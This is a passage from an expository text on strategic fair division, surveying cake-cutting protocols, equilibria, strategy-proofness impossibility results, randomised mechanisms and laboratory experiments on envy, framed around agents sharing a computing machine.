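*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) examines how far this extends by defining a class of "generalized cut and choose" protocols. These use only three kinds of instruction: an agent makes a cut, an agent chooses a piece, or the protocol branches according to earlier choices and the order of the cuts. The class includes cut-and-choose, Even–Paz, Selfridge–Conway and the marking version of Dubins–Spanier, but not moving-knife protocols. The paper assumes that the agents know one another's valuations completely.

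Their first theorem shows that every protocol in the class with a bounded number of steps has an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium for any valuations and any ε greater than zero. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating at any point. The ε is necessary because an agent may want to cut as close as possible to another cut without touching it, and no closest point exists. The second theorem removes the ε by changing how the protocol handles ties. For any such protocol and any given valuations, some version that differs only when two cuts coincide has an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. The right version can depend on the valuations, so a scheduler that doesn't know them may not know which version to use.

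Every equilibrium is still proportional. An agent with less than 1/*n* could guarantee itself 1/*n* by switching to the honest strategy, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, every agent gets at least 1/*n* − ε in an ε-equilibrium.

Misreporting can create envy even under the Selfridge–Conway procedure. Suppose that after the trim, A cares only about one untrimmed piece and B only about the other. C values A's favourite at 1/7 of the cake, B's at 0, the trimmed piece at 1/14 and the trimmings at 11/14. If C takes A's favourite, C has to divide the trimmings. A and B don't value the trimmings, and their strategies are to take whichever parts C values most, so C gets at most a third of the trimmings' value. Its total is then at most 17/42, about 40 percent of the cake. If C takes the trimmed piece instead, B divides the trimmings into one part worth nothing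 to C and two worth 11/28 each. C takes one of the two valuable parts and A takes the other. C prefers this outcome because its share is now 13/28, about 46 percent, even though it envies A, whose share it values at 15/28.

The example depends on A and B being completely indifferent to the trimmings, so they lose nothing however they arrange them. It proves that envy can occur in equilibrium, but not that it usually does.

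The third theorem shows that the class contains a protocol whose Nash equilibrium outcomes, whenever all valuations are strictly positive, are exactly the envy-free divisions of the whole cake that give each agent one unbroken piece. In this "Thieves Protocol", one agent proposes a division with one piece for each agent. Each agent in turn may then steal part of a proposed piece, but not all of it. If an agent steals, it keeps what it stole, everyone else gets nothing and the procedure ends. An envious agent would gain by stealing almost all of the piece it envies, so a proposal that causes envy can't be the outcome in equilibrium. Stealing can't happen in equilibrium either, because the thief could always have taken a little more.

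This rule would be a reckless way to share a machine, because one agent's miscalculation can leave the others with no time at all, and honesty no longer guarantees anyone a minimum. Brânzei and colleagues leave open when the rule's equilibria would arise in practice, and whether any protocol in the class always has subgame-perfect equilibria and only envy-free ones.

A less drastic option is to use a procedure that guarantees only proportionality. Brânzei and Miltersen's *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* studies the moving-knife version of Dubins–Spanier, with strategies that set, for each round, the value at which the agent calls "stop". If all valuations are strictly positive, every pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomisation) is envy-free, because an agent that envied another's piece could have called "stop" just before the knife reached the end of it. Conversely, every envy-free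 division into single pieces can arise in equilibrium if ties are broken suitably. This includes the division that Stromquist's four knives produce for the twelve-hour night, whereas honest play under Dubins–Spanier left B envious. So in equilibrium Dubins–Spanier can rule out envy where Selfridge–Conway can't, although the result holds only for these simple strategies and for agents that know one another's valuations.

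### Learning what the others want

Brânzei and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge by pointing out that agents can learn a lot about each other from historical data. When the same agents share a machine every night, the record of their cuts and choices provides such data.

Each round of cut-and-choose reveals which side of the cut contains the chooser's midpoint, the point that divides the cake into two pieces the chooser values equally. If the chooser takes the right-hand piece, its midpoint lies to the right of the cut. Kyropoulou and colleagues model this for a cake with 600 possible positions. A cutter that always cuts in the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten rounds are enough to find the midpoint, since 2¹⁰ (1,024) is greater than 600.

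Suppose B cuts and C chooses every night, and C always takes the piece it prefers. On the first night B cuts honestly at hour 4, and C takes the later piece. On the second night B cuts at hour 8, and C takes the earlier one. C's midpoint must therefore lie between hours 4 and 8, and B can narrow that range to less than a minute in eight more nights. B loses points during the search, getting only the last four hours on the second night, worth 10 points. But once it knows the midpoint, B can cut just before hour 6 every night and collect almost 40 points, while C's share falls from 36 to about 30.

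Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, prove that this works against any chooser that always takes its favourite piece. Over *T* rounds, the cutter's total shortfall, compared with what it would get if it knew the midpoint from the start, grows only as fast as log *T*. If the chooser sometimes takes the piece it likes less, but its losses from doing so grow no faster than $T^{\alpha}$, for some α below 1 that the cutter knows, the cutter can still keep its shortfall to about $T^{(\alpha+1)/2}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. It does so by repeating each test cut many times and following the majority of the chooser's answers. A cutter that doesn't know α can hold its shortfall to the order of *T*/log *T*, so its average loss per round still shrinks towards zero, but much more slowly.

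With more cuts, B can take more. With three, it could claim hours 0–3 and 4–8, worth 45 points to it, and leave C with hour 3–4 and the last four hours, worth exactly 30 to C. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026), which mentions the daily assignment of computing resources as a setting, shows that extra cuts also make the chooser's preferences harder to learn. For any fixed number of cuts above one, the cutter's shortfall against a chooser that always takes its favourite grows roughly with the square root of *T*, so a hundred times as many rounds means about ten times the shortfall. With one cut, the same increase in rounds adds only a constant amount to the shortfall. If the cutter may divide the cake into two sets of any shape, the shortfall grows almost as fast as *T* itself.

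These results concern two agents. The three-agent Selfridge–Conway procedure probably reveals more in a single night, because an honest trim shows that an agent values two pieces exactly equally, while a choice shows only which piece it prefers. If A cuts at hours 4 and 8 and B trims off the first hour, A learns that B values hours 1–4 exactly as much as hours 4–8.

### How a chooser can defend itself

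When the cut falls near the point where the chooser values both pieces equally, the chooser can mislead the cutter and give up little value. If B cuts at 5:50, C values the earlier piece at 29.5 points and the later one at 30.5. If C takes the earlier piece, C loses one point and B loses more than 18.

An agent can gain overall by choosing a piece it values less. *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) gives an example in which the cutter cuts a cake of length 1 in the middle on the first day, then moves the cut by 0.1 towards the chosen piece on the second. The chooser values the part from 0.4 to 0.5 at just under half the cake and the part from 0.5 to 1 at just over half. If it chooses honestly, it gets about 1.1 cakes' worth of value over the two days. If it takes the slightly worse left-hand piece first, the cut moves to 0.4, so the right-hand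 piece on the second day contains everything it values, and its total is about 1.5. To plan this, the chooser has to know how the cutter will react.

*Dueling Over Dessert* gives a defence that needs no such knowledge. The chooser mentally divides the cake into √*T* intervals that it values equally. For each interval, it keeps a separate record and alternates between taking the left and the right piece whenever the cut falls there. Plain alternation would be disastrous, because the cutter could cut at the very edge of the cake and leave the chooser with nothing every time. With separate records, the cutter can gain only about the value of one interval per round. The chooser's average share is at least 1/2 − 1/√*T*, whatever the cutter does, and the cutter's average is at most

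$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(\frac{\Delta}{2\delta} + 2\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where δ and Δ are the lowest and highest values per unit of length that either agent places on any part of the cake, whose total length is 1.

For B and C, δ is 0.5 and Δ is 2. After 400 rounds, the formula caps B's average at 70 percent of the cake, which doesn't protect C because B gets only 67 percent by exploiting C outright. After 10,000 rounds, the cap is 54 percent. That many rounds would take 27 years if the agents divided the machine nightly, but about ten weeks if they divided it every ten minutes. The defence also doesn't restore the 36 points that C had when B was honest. A chooser that always takes its favourite piece gets at least half even without the defence. The defence reduces the cutter's share to about half as well, which makes the outcome more equal but doesn't make the chooser better off.

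Tamuz and colleagues instead change the rules so that a chooser has less reason to hide its preferences. In their setting, the chooser faces a cutter each day, possibly a different one, and every cutter can see the earlier choices. They call a protocol non-exploitable if the cutter can never be sure which piece an honest chooser will take. Ordinary cut-and-choose fails this test on the second day, because a cutter that repeats the first day's division knows which piece an honest chooser will take.

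Their remedy is a forced cut, made by the scheduler. On the first night, the scheduler cuts at hour 6, and B makes one cut in each half. C then chooses between two pieces, the first and third slices or the second and fourth. If B cuts at 1:45 and 9:00, it values each piece at 30 points. C takes the second and fourth slices, which it values at 37.5. The next night, the scheduler cuts in the middle of a stretch that was in every piece C has chosen so far, here 1:45 to 6:00. The time just before the new cut goes into one piece and the time just after it into the other. C's choices so far are consistent with it caring almost only about the time just before the cut, or almost only about the time just after it, so B can't tell which piece C will take.

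This uses three cuts a night but normally gives each agent two separate stints on the machine. The scheduler must also adapt its cut to earlier choices. Tamuz and colleagues prove that if the forced cuts follow a fixed plan, no constant number of cuts per day is enough once the number of days is large. The method only prevents an agent from being certain that it will gain by misreporting. A cautious cutter, which maximises the least it can get, will divide the cake evenly, but one that is willing to bet on a likely guess may still gain. Tamuz and colleagues leave the case of more than two agents open.

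## Can any fair procedure make honesty the best choice?

Forced cuts can make a lie risky, but a strategy-proof procedure must make honesty at least as good as any lie, even for an agent that knows all the other valuations. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic procedure, meaning one that uses no randomness, can be both strategy-proof and proportional. This answered a question that *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) had left open.

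The conflict arises even when there are only two agents, each agent places some value on every minute, and each agent's value per minute is constant within each of a few blocks. It remains even if the procedure may leave the machine idle for part of the night. Since an envy-free division of the whole cake is proportional, the theorem also rules out strategy-proof procedures that always produce such a division.

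### How the contradiction arises

The proof assumes that a strategy-proof and proportional procedure exists and applies it to six pairs of valuations. Two agents, P and Q, share a twelve-hour night. In the table, each agent's four numbers are its values per hour for hours 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and 9–12, and ε is a tiny positive number.

| Case | P's values | Q's values | P must get | Q must get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
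| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | six hours (call them 0–6) | the other six |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | 0–6 | 6–12 |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | 0–3 and 6–9 | 3–6 and 9–12 |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | 0–3 and 6–9 | 3–6 and 9–12 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | 0–6 | 6–12 |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | no division works | |

In case 1, both agents value all hours equally, so each must get exactly six. It doesn't matter which six, so we can label P's share as hours 0–6.

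In case 2, Q cares almost only about hours 6–12. P still needs six hours for its fair half, so Q can get at most six. If Q reported that all hours were equal, the reports would match case 1, and the scheduler would give Q hours 6–12, the best six hours it could have. A strategy-proof procedure must therefore give Q those hours when Q reports honestly.

In case 3, P values the late hours twice as much as the early ones. It can't get more than six hours, because then P in case 2, which cares only about the amount of time, would gain by reporting the valuation from case 3. With at most six hours, P needs at least three late ones to reach half of its total value. Q also needs three late hours, since it would need an enormous number of early hours to make up for losing even a few minutes of late time. Each agent therefore gets exactly three early and three late hours, and we can label P's as 0–3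 and 6–9.

The same argument applies to cases 4 and 5. In case 4, P could report its valuation from case 3 and get the six hours it likes best, so it must also get them when it is honest. In case 5, Q could report its valuation from case 2 and get hours 6–12, so it must also get those hours when it is honest.

Case 6 combines P from case 4 with Q from case 5. P could claim to value all hours equally, which would produce case 5 and give it hours 0–6. An honest P must therefore get almost all of hours 0–3, which hold nearly all the value for P. Q values the night at 9, so its fair half is 4.5. But Q can get only about three of the later hours, because otherwise Q in case 4 would gain by reporting its valuation from case 6. The missing 1.5 has to come from hours 0–3, which P needs almost entirely.

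Bu and colleagues prove that the conflict between fairness and strategy-proofness persists even if the procedure guarantees each agent only 97.4 percent of its fair share, or 48.7 percent of the cake when there are two agents. They leave open whether a strategy-proof procedure could guarantee a smaller share.

It doesn't help to require only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by lying as long as the others are honest. Any set of reports could be the other agents' true valuations, so if an agent can gain by lying against some set of reports, it can also gain by lying when those reports are honest.

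### Procedures that ask questions

Honesty is harder to guarantee when the scheduler asks one question at a time. *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends* (Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia, 2013) studies agents whose value per minute follows a straight line between break points. For *n* agents with *k* break points in total, it gives an envy-free procedure in which the number of queries grows no faster than *n*⁶*k* log *k*. It also shows that no envy-free procedure can be strategy-proof if its number of queries is limited by any function of *n* and *k*.

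In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen reach a stronger conclusion without requiring envy-freeness. Under mild technical conditions, any deterministic strategy-proof query procedure for two agents always gives the whole cake to the same agent, whatever the agents' valuations. With more than two agents, at least one always gets nothing. In their slides about the theorem, they state it for "hungry" agents, which value every part of the cake.

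Selfridge–Conway is a deterministic query procedure that guarantees every honest agent a third. Under the conditions of this theorem, no change to its queries could make it strategy-proof and keep that guarantee. The possible ways around this result are to restrict the valuations, add randomness, or stop using reports.

### Agents with simpler valuations

Chen and colleagues found a strategy-proof procedure for agents that can use only certain hours and value all of those hours equally. Their example is a shared computing server that each researcher can use only at certain times. The procedure is also envy-free, and no other division could make one agent better off without making another worse off.

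Suppose P can use hours 0–7 and Q can use hours 4–11. Each has four hours that only it wants, and they both want hours 4–7. The scheduler gives each agent its own four hours and splits the three shared hours equally, so each gets five and a half. Neither agent wants the last hour, so the machine is idle then.

If P hides its first hour, the scheduler counts only ten wanted hours and gives each agent five. P loses a whole hour and gains only half an hour of the contested time, so it ends up with half an hour less than if it had told the truth. If P instead claims that it can use the last hour, each agent gets six hours, but only five of P's are useful, so it again ends up half an hour short.

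With more agents, the scheduler first serves the group with the fewest wanted hours per agent. If one agent wants the first hour, a second wants the first four hours and a third wants the first six, the first agent gets its hour and the other two get two and a half hours each.

The procedure depends on leaving unwanted hours idle. If the scheduler gave them to P, P could hide hours that only it wanted and receive them anyway. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong solve this problem for two agents in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (2018). P starts at the beginning of the night and Q at the end. They move towards each other, taking usable time at the same speed and skipping the rest.

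The result depends on where each agent starts. If P wants the first six hours and Q wants all twelve, each gets six useful hours. If they swap valuations, P gets nine and Q gets three. Bei and colleagues prove that when the whole cake must go to the agents, no deterministic procedure can be strategy-proof and envy-free without its result depending on the agents' identities.

Another exception covers agents whose value per minute never rises during the night, for example because every job has a deadline. Bu and colleagues let these agents take their shares in a fixed order. The first agent's report divides the night into blocks of constant value, and that agent gets the last 1/*n* of each block. The next agent does the same with the remaining time, taking 1/(*n* − 1) of each of its blocks, and so on.

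An agent always gets the end of a block, where its value can't be higher than elsewhere in the block. If it reports honestly, its value is constant within each block, so the end is as good as any other part. If it hides a drop in value, it gets the less valuable end of an uneven block. The division is envy-free, but the first agent never gets more than 1/*n* by its own valuation. The method also fails if even one agent prefers the morning while the others prefer the evening.

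### Equal pieces assigned at random

A simple way to divide the night is to cut it at every time when either agent's value changes, then split each resulting block in half. This is envy-free, but Chen and colleagues show how an agent that always gets the first half of each block can exploit it. Suppose P wants only hours 0–6 and Q values every hour of the night equally. If P is honest, it gets hours 0–3 and 6–9, which include half of what it wanted. If P claims to value every hour equally too, it gets hours 0–6, which is everything it wanted.

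P's lie works because P knows which half it will get. If the scheduler assigns the halves by tossing a coin after receiving the reports, the same lie gives P everything or nothing with equal probability. P still gets half on average, but it would have been certain to get half by being honest.

Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, and Chen and colleagues independently proposed the general version. The scheduler divides the cake into *n* pieces $C_1,\dots,C_n$ such that every agent, according to its report, values every piece at exactly 1/*n*. It then assigns the pieces at random. Each piece goes to agent *i* with probability 1/*n*, so by its true valuation $v_i$ the agent expects

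$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,v_i(C_j) = \frac{1}{n}\,v_i(C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_n) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The agent's report affects where the cuts fall, but the pieces always add up to the whole cake, so no report can change this average. If the agent is honest, every piece is worth exactly 1/*n* to it, and it envies nobody. Lying can make the pieces unequal in value to the agent, which adds risk without raising the average.

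Such a division exists by a theorem of Jerzy Neyman, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Chen and colleagues show how to construct one for agents whose value per minute is linear between break points. When values are constant within blocks, the scheduler can split each block into *n* equal lengths.

However, equal random pieces don't let agents gain from their different preferences. In the first example, where three agents share a night, A, B and C would get 33⅓ points each, less than any of them got from the envy-free division.

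Mossel and Tamuz recover part of the difference with a random proposal. The scheduler draws a division without looking at the reports, then adopts it if every agent's reported value for its proposed share is above 1/*n*. Otherwise, it uses the random assignment of equal pieces. An agent's report can affect only whether the scheduler accepts the proposal, and the agent benefits from acceptance exactly when its true value for its proposed share is above 1/*n*. Honesty therefore maximises the agent's expected value.

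Suppose the scheduler draws at random one of the six ways to give A, B and C one block each. Only the division that gives B the evening, A the small hours and C the morning passes the test. On average A gets 33.6 points, B 37.8 and C 39.4. These gains are small because the draw passes only one time in six. The division that passes is also the one that left A envying B.

Chance is essential here. Mossel and Tamuz show that no deterministic strategy-proof procedure can give every agent exactly 1/*n* when the reports are identical and more than 1/*n* whenever they differ. Suppose three agents report the same valuation and each gets a third, but A actually values every part of its share and nothing else. A gets everything it wants by copying the others' report, so an honest report would have to give it that whole share too. The other two agents would then divide what they both value at two thirds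 of the cake, so they couldn't both get more than a third, as the procedure requires when reports differ.

These procedures are strategy-proof only on average. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) points out that honesty is a dominant strategy for risk-neutral agents, which care only about expected value. An agent whose owner gains nothing from a half-finished job may prefer P's gamble between everything and nothing to a certain half. Bu and colleagues add that a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find. A capable agent also has more reason than most to look for a weakness in that source. An agent that can predict the draw knows which piece it will get and can exploit the procedure as P did.

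### Equal shares of known types

The scheduler doesn't need reports if it already knows where the resource changes. Suppose it has 100 hours on each of two types of machine, and each agent values all hours on the same type equally. The scheduler can give every agent an equal number of hours on each type. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, note that this rule is strategy-proof, proportional and envy-free. Bu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because the agents can't change the boundaries between the types.

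Equal shares can waste much of the compute's value. Suppose P values all the hours on the first type at 9 points and all those on the second at 1, written (9, 1), while Q's valuation is (1, 9). Equal shares give each agent 5 points, but each would get 9 if P took the whole first type and Q the whole second. Equal shares thus yield 10 of the 18 points available. The loss can grow with the number of agents. If ten agents each want only one type, and each wants a different one, equal shares give them a tenth of what they could have had.

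A scheduler can recover some of this value with a fixed offer, using the same reasoning as Mossel and Tamuz. It starts from equal shares and offers to exchange P's half of the second type for Q's half of the first. The exchange goes ahead only if both accept. Neither agent can change the terms, so each does best by accepting exactly when the exchange benefits it. Here both accept, and each gets 9 points. But the scheduler has to choose the offer in advance. If it had offered the opposite exchange, both agents would have refused and stayed at 5.

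Bu and colleagues mention another strategy-proof procedure for known types, by Richard Cole and co-authors. It guarantees each agent at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of what it would get from the division that maximises the product of all the agents' values. For the ten agents that want different types, this is much better than a tenth. For P and Q, it guarantees only 3.3 points, less than they get from equal shares.

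### Lies that aren't obvious

The remaining approaches accept that some lies benefit the liar and try to make them unattractive. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) adapts a test by Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill. A beneficial lie is obvious if its best outcome is better than the best outcome of honesty, or if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of honesty. A procedure is not obviously manipulable if it allows no such lie.

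Cut-and-choose fails the test. An honest cutter always gets exactly half, while a cutter that makes uneven pieces may get the larger one. Selfridge–Conway fails for a similar reason. An honest cutter can never get more than two thirds of the cake, but a dishonest cutter can put almost everything it values into one piece, which it could get if the other two agents don't want it.

Leftmost Leaves passes the test because no lie improves an agent's best case or worst case. In the best case, the other agents leave with slivers and an honest agent gets almost the whole cake. In the worst case, an honest agent gets a piece it values at 1/*n* of the cake. An agent that marks too early may have to leave with a smaller piece, and if it marks too late, another agent may leave with a piece that the late marker values at more than 1/*n*.

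Small changes to the questions affect the result. Ortega and Segal-Halevi give an example with five agents for the version in which agents always mark 1/*n* of the original cake. One of them, which values all parts of the cake equally, sees another agent leave with the first tenth. It can then secure 20 percent of the cake with an honest mark, but marking a quarter of what remains guarantees it at least 22.5 percent. The moving-knife version also fails, because an agent can see how far the knife has moved and knows that stopping it now would bring only a fair share.

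An envy-free procedure can also pass the test if the scheduler collects full reports. Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove this for the Nash rule, which chooses the division that maximizes the product of the agents' reported values.

This guarantee protects only against agents that limit their reasoning to the best and worst cases, which are easy to work out. A capable agent can also estimate how likely the cases in between are. In an earlier example, a false mark tripled A's share under this procedure, and an agent that knows roughly what the others want can find such a lie with little calculation.

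### Lies that might backfire

Bu and colleagues propose a test called risk-averse truthfulness. A procedure passes if every lie that could benefit an agent could also leave it worse off than honesty, depending on what the other agents report. The stronger "proportional" version requires that the procedure be proportional and that every lie that could benefit an agent could also leave it with less than 1/*n* of the total value, by its own valuation.

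Cut-and-choose passes the stronger test because the chooser has no reason to lie, and a cutter that makes uneven pieces may be left with the smaller one. Dubins–Spanier fails both tests, and Even–Paz fails the stronger one.

Splitting every block in a fixed order also fails. Suppose P always gets the first half of each block and values hours 0–6 twice as much as hours 6–12. An honest report gives P exactly half of its value. If P hides the drop at hour 6 and Q reports no changes, P gets hours 0–6, which hold two thirds of its value. Wherever Q reports changes, P still gets at least half, because it gets the first half of each block and its value never rises during the night.

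Bu and colleagues repair this by rotating the order from block to block. P then can't tell which part of a block it will get unless it knows where the other agents' values change. The repaired procedure is envy-free and risk-averse truthful, but it has the same drawback as random equal pieces, because every honest agent gets exactly 1/*n*.

The test assumes that agents don't know each other's valuations and avoid any lie that would backfire under even one combination of reports, however unlikely. But an agent that maximises expected value will give little weight to a remote risk, and agents may learn each other's valuations from past cuts and choices.

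Hartman and colleagues measure how much an agent needs to know about the others to lie safely, meaning that the lie never hurts it and sometimes helps. Their "RAT-degree" is the smallest number of other agents whose reports an agent may have to know before it can find a safe lie. A degree of 0 means an agent can lie safely without knowing anything about the others. If no safe lie exists even with full knowledge, the degree is *n*, and the procedure is strategy-proof.

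A procedure that gives each part of the cake to the agent reporting the highest value for it has degree 0, because an agent can safely double all its reported values. If the scheduler first scales every report to the same total, the degree rises to 1 for three or more agents. Two variants of the moving-knife procedure also have degree 1. The rotating division of blocks has degree *n* − 1, the highest possible for a deterministic proportional procedure.

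Hartman and colleagues also designed a procedure of degree *n* − 1 that takes advantage of differences in taste. The scheduler puts the agents in an order and chooses the proportional division that is best for the first agent, breaking ties in favor of the second agent, then the third, and so on. The order depends on all the reports, and a change in one report can turn any order into any other. So unless an agent knows every other report, it can't rule out that a lie will move it from first place to last.

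A high degree is most useful in large groups. With two agents, *n* − 1 is 1, so a liar needs to know only the other agent's report. With three agents, it needs to know two reports, and both may become predictable if the agents share a machine every night. The measure also doesn't account for an agent willing to gamble.

### Limiting what a lie can gain

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which lying can multiply the value an agent would get from reporting honestly. A strategy-proof procedure has a ratio of 1. The worst cases described earlier give the classical procedures a ratio of *n*. Huang, Tao and colleagues report in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) that the Nash rule has a ratio of 2 for divisible goods of known types, however many agents there are. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same bound for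 a related problem in which voters divide a budget. The bound holds even if each additional unit of money brings voters less benefit than the one before.

Unlike the tests based on caution or ignorance, this bound also applies to an agent that knows everything and calculates perfectly. But the conclusion that the agent won't lie depends on its limits. Huang and colleagues argue that a possible doubling is a reasonably limited temptation, because finding the best lie requires full knowledge of the others' preferences and may take a lot of computation. Bu and colleagues find this kind of guarantee unconvincing, because agents will still misreport and their behaviour becomes hard to predict. For agents that can calculate easily, Bu and colleagues' argument is stronger.

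The example with two machine types shows that an agent can gain a little by misreporting while harming the other agent much more. If P and Q honestly report (9, 1) and (1, 9), the Nash rule gives each agent the type it prefers, worth 9 points. Suppose P instead reports (2, 8), pretending to prefer the second type, but less strongly than Q does. The rule still gives P all of the first type and adds three eighths of the second as compensation. P's true value rises by about 4 percent to 9.375, while Q's falls by 37.5 percent to 5.625.

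Q could tell the mirror-image lie and report (8, 2). If both agents lie, the rule gives each of them the type it doesn't want. Each cell shows P's points first and Q's second:

| | Q is honest | Q reports (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P is honest | 9 and 9 | 5.625 and 9.375 |
| P reports (2, 8) | 9.375 and 5.625 | 1 and 1 |

If P must choose between these two reports, it gains on average by lying only if it is more than 92.5 percent sure that Q will be honest. A capable agent's best report therefore depends on what it believes about the other agent, which supports the objection that behaviour becomes unpredictable.

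Even so, an honest agent loses nothing if the scheduler replaces equal shares with the Nash rule. Equal shares give it exactly 1/*n* of its total value, and the Nash rule guarantees it at least that much whatever the others report, so only agents that lie can end up with less. If P and Q each lie independently with the same probability, the Nash rule gives them more on average than equal shares as long as that probability is below about 64 percent.

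## Do envy-free procedures still do better when people game them?

In the laboratory, people often ignore the recommended strategies, and envy-free procedures then leave some of them envious. Kyropoulou and colleagues ran two experiments in which people divided cakes for money, and in both, Selfridge–Conway produced less envy than the proportional procedures. The difference was large when the opponents were honest computer programs, but much smaller when they were other people.

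Before this study, there was almost no evidence on how people cut cakes, because earlier laboratory studies had used money or separate objects. The only modern application of cake-cutting that Kyropoulou and colleagues know of is in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company that wants to mine the international seabed must propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and an international authority then decides which part to reserve.

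### The two experiments

The first experiment has data on the cuts of 133 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Essex. They played against automata that always followed the recommended strategy, although the researchers didn't tell them so. In the second experiment, 114 people played against one another.

In the first experiment, the cake was a line of 600 positions on a screen. Each subject wanted 120 of them, marked in green and worth one point each. Subjects divided each cake seven times while everyone's valuations stayed the same. For the first five rounds, they saw only their own valuation, the piece they received and what the other pieces would have been worth to them. In the last two rounds, they also saw their opponents' valuations.

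In the first experiment, the researchers drew two rounds at random and paid subjects £1 for every ten points they earned in those rounds, plus £5 for turning up. Subjects earned £14 on average. The software suggested the honest cut and showed how many points it guaranteed, with a note that a different cut might bring more points or fewer.

In the first experiment's sequential procedures, the human always made the first cut, which under Selfridge–Conway meant placing two cuts. The software did everything else, including giving the subject the better of the two remaining parts of the trimmings. The experiment therefore tested whether people would cut honestly, but not whether they could carry out the whole procedure.

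### How people misreported

People misreported in at least 40 percent of cases under every procedure, and in up to 85 percent under some. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure where honest play was consistently more common than misreporting.

These rates depend on the definition of honesty. An earlier version of the paper, which covers only the first experiment, counts a subject as honest if their score is within five points of what the suggested cut would have earned. By that measure, 65 percent of subjects were honest in their first round of Selfridge–Conway, but more than 55 percent misreported profitably once they could see the automata's valuations. Judged by where people cut, only about a tenth of first cuts across all procedures were honest, and many of the false cuts made no difference to the score.

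The valuations in the paper's appendix make it possible to work out what subjects could have earned. The table compares this with the average scores in the first experiment:

| Procedure | Honest score | Possible by misreporting | Average, round 1 | Average, round 5 | Average, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 60 | 120 | 68 | 82 | 89 |
| Symmetric cut-and-choose | 90 | 120 | 81 | 91 | 91 |
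| Dubins–Spanier, three agents | 40 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Selfridge–Conway | 40 | at least 60 | 40 | 44 | 50 |

In cut-and-choose, a subject who cut honestly, at position 120, got 60 points. The automaton's midpoint was at position 480, to the right of everything the subject wanted, so a subject who cut just before it would have received all 120 points. Even in the last round, with the automaton's valuation on the screen, subjects averaged only 89.

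In the symmetric version, the best misreport went in the opposite direction. The subject's honest mark was at position 300 and the automaton's was at 220, so the software cut at 260 and the subject got 90 points. Moving the mark left to 240 would have earned all 120 points. But many subjects had just learned to cut further to the right and kept doing so. In the first round, they averaged nine points less than they would have earned by being honest.

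Kyropoulou and colleagues also looked for cuts that were certain to leave the cutter worse off. For example, if the chooser has just taken the right-hand piece and the cutter then cuts further to the left, the chooser will take the right-hand piece again and the cutter will get less than before. In the first experiment, 76 percent of cutters made at least one cut of this kind, as did 70 percent in the second. By halving the remaining range every round, a cutter could have narrowed the automaton's midpoint to about 19 possible positions in the five rounds without information.

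Strategy-proof rules don't necessarily stop such mistakes. Kyropoulou and colleagues cite several studies, including work on medical graduates applying for hospital posts, in which people misreported even though they could not gain by it.

### How much envy was left

Even a one-point preference for another player's piece counted as envy. The table shows how often it occurred with three agents:

| Procedure | First experiment, valuations hidden | First experiment, valuations shown | First experiment, all rounds | Second experiment, all rounds |
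|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge–Conway | 30% | 24% | 29% | 16% |
| Last diminisher | 51% | 42% | 49% | 19% |
| Dubins–Spanier | 62% | 71% | 64% | 24% |

The first experiment also covered groups of two and four. With two agents, envy occurred in 7 percent of cases under ordinary cut-and-choose and 18 percent under the symmetric version. With four, it occurred in 55 percent under last diminisher, 77 percent under Dubins–Spanier and 93 percent under Even–Paz. The ranking of the three-agent procedures stayed the same when the researchers ignored differences of five points or less.

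Selfridge–Conway protects honest agents from envy, so all the envious people in the table's first row hadn't followed the recommended strategy, on purpose or by mistake. Under the two proportional procedures, honest players can be envious too. An agent that intends to be honest would therefore have reason to prefer Selfridge–Conway even if the overall rates of envy were equal.

The size of the gap in the first experiment also depends on the valuations, which the researchers chose separately for each procedure. An honest subject saw three pieces worth 40 points each under Selfridge–Conway, but left first with 40 points under Dubins–Spanier. If the automata then divided the rest by the usual rule, one of them got a piece worth 80 points to the subject. With other valuations, honest players might have envied nobody under Dubins–Spanier, and its envy rate could have been much lower.

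Under last diminisher, however, some of the envy may come from the wording of the advice. The on-screen advice was to cut at 40 points "in each stage". A subject who took this literally got 40 points and left the last automaton a piece worth 60. An honest subject who instead took half of what remained in the second stage got 50 points and envied nobody.

Seeing the automata's valuations reduced envy under Selfridge–Conway but increased it under Dubins–Spanier. Under Selfridge–Conway, a subject who knew the valuations could move the second cut from position 400 to 380. This raised the subject's score from 40 to 60 and left nobody envious. The automata lost nothing because neither of them valued those positions. Under Dubins–Spanier, a subject could earn 80 points by marking just before the first automaton's mark at position 180. A subject who marked beyond it lost that piece to the automaton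 and could get no more than 40. This may be why envy rose when subjects saw the valuations, while their average score fell slightly.

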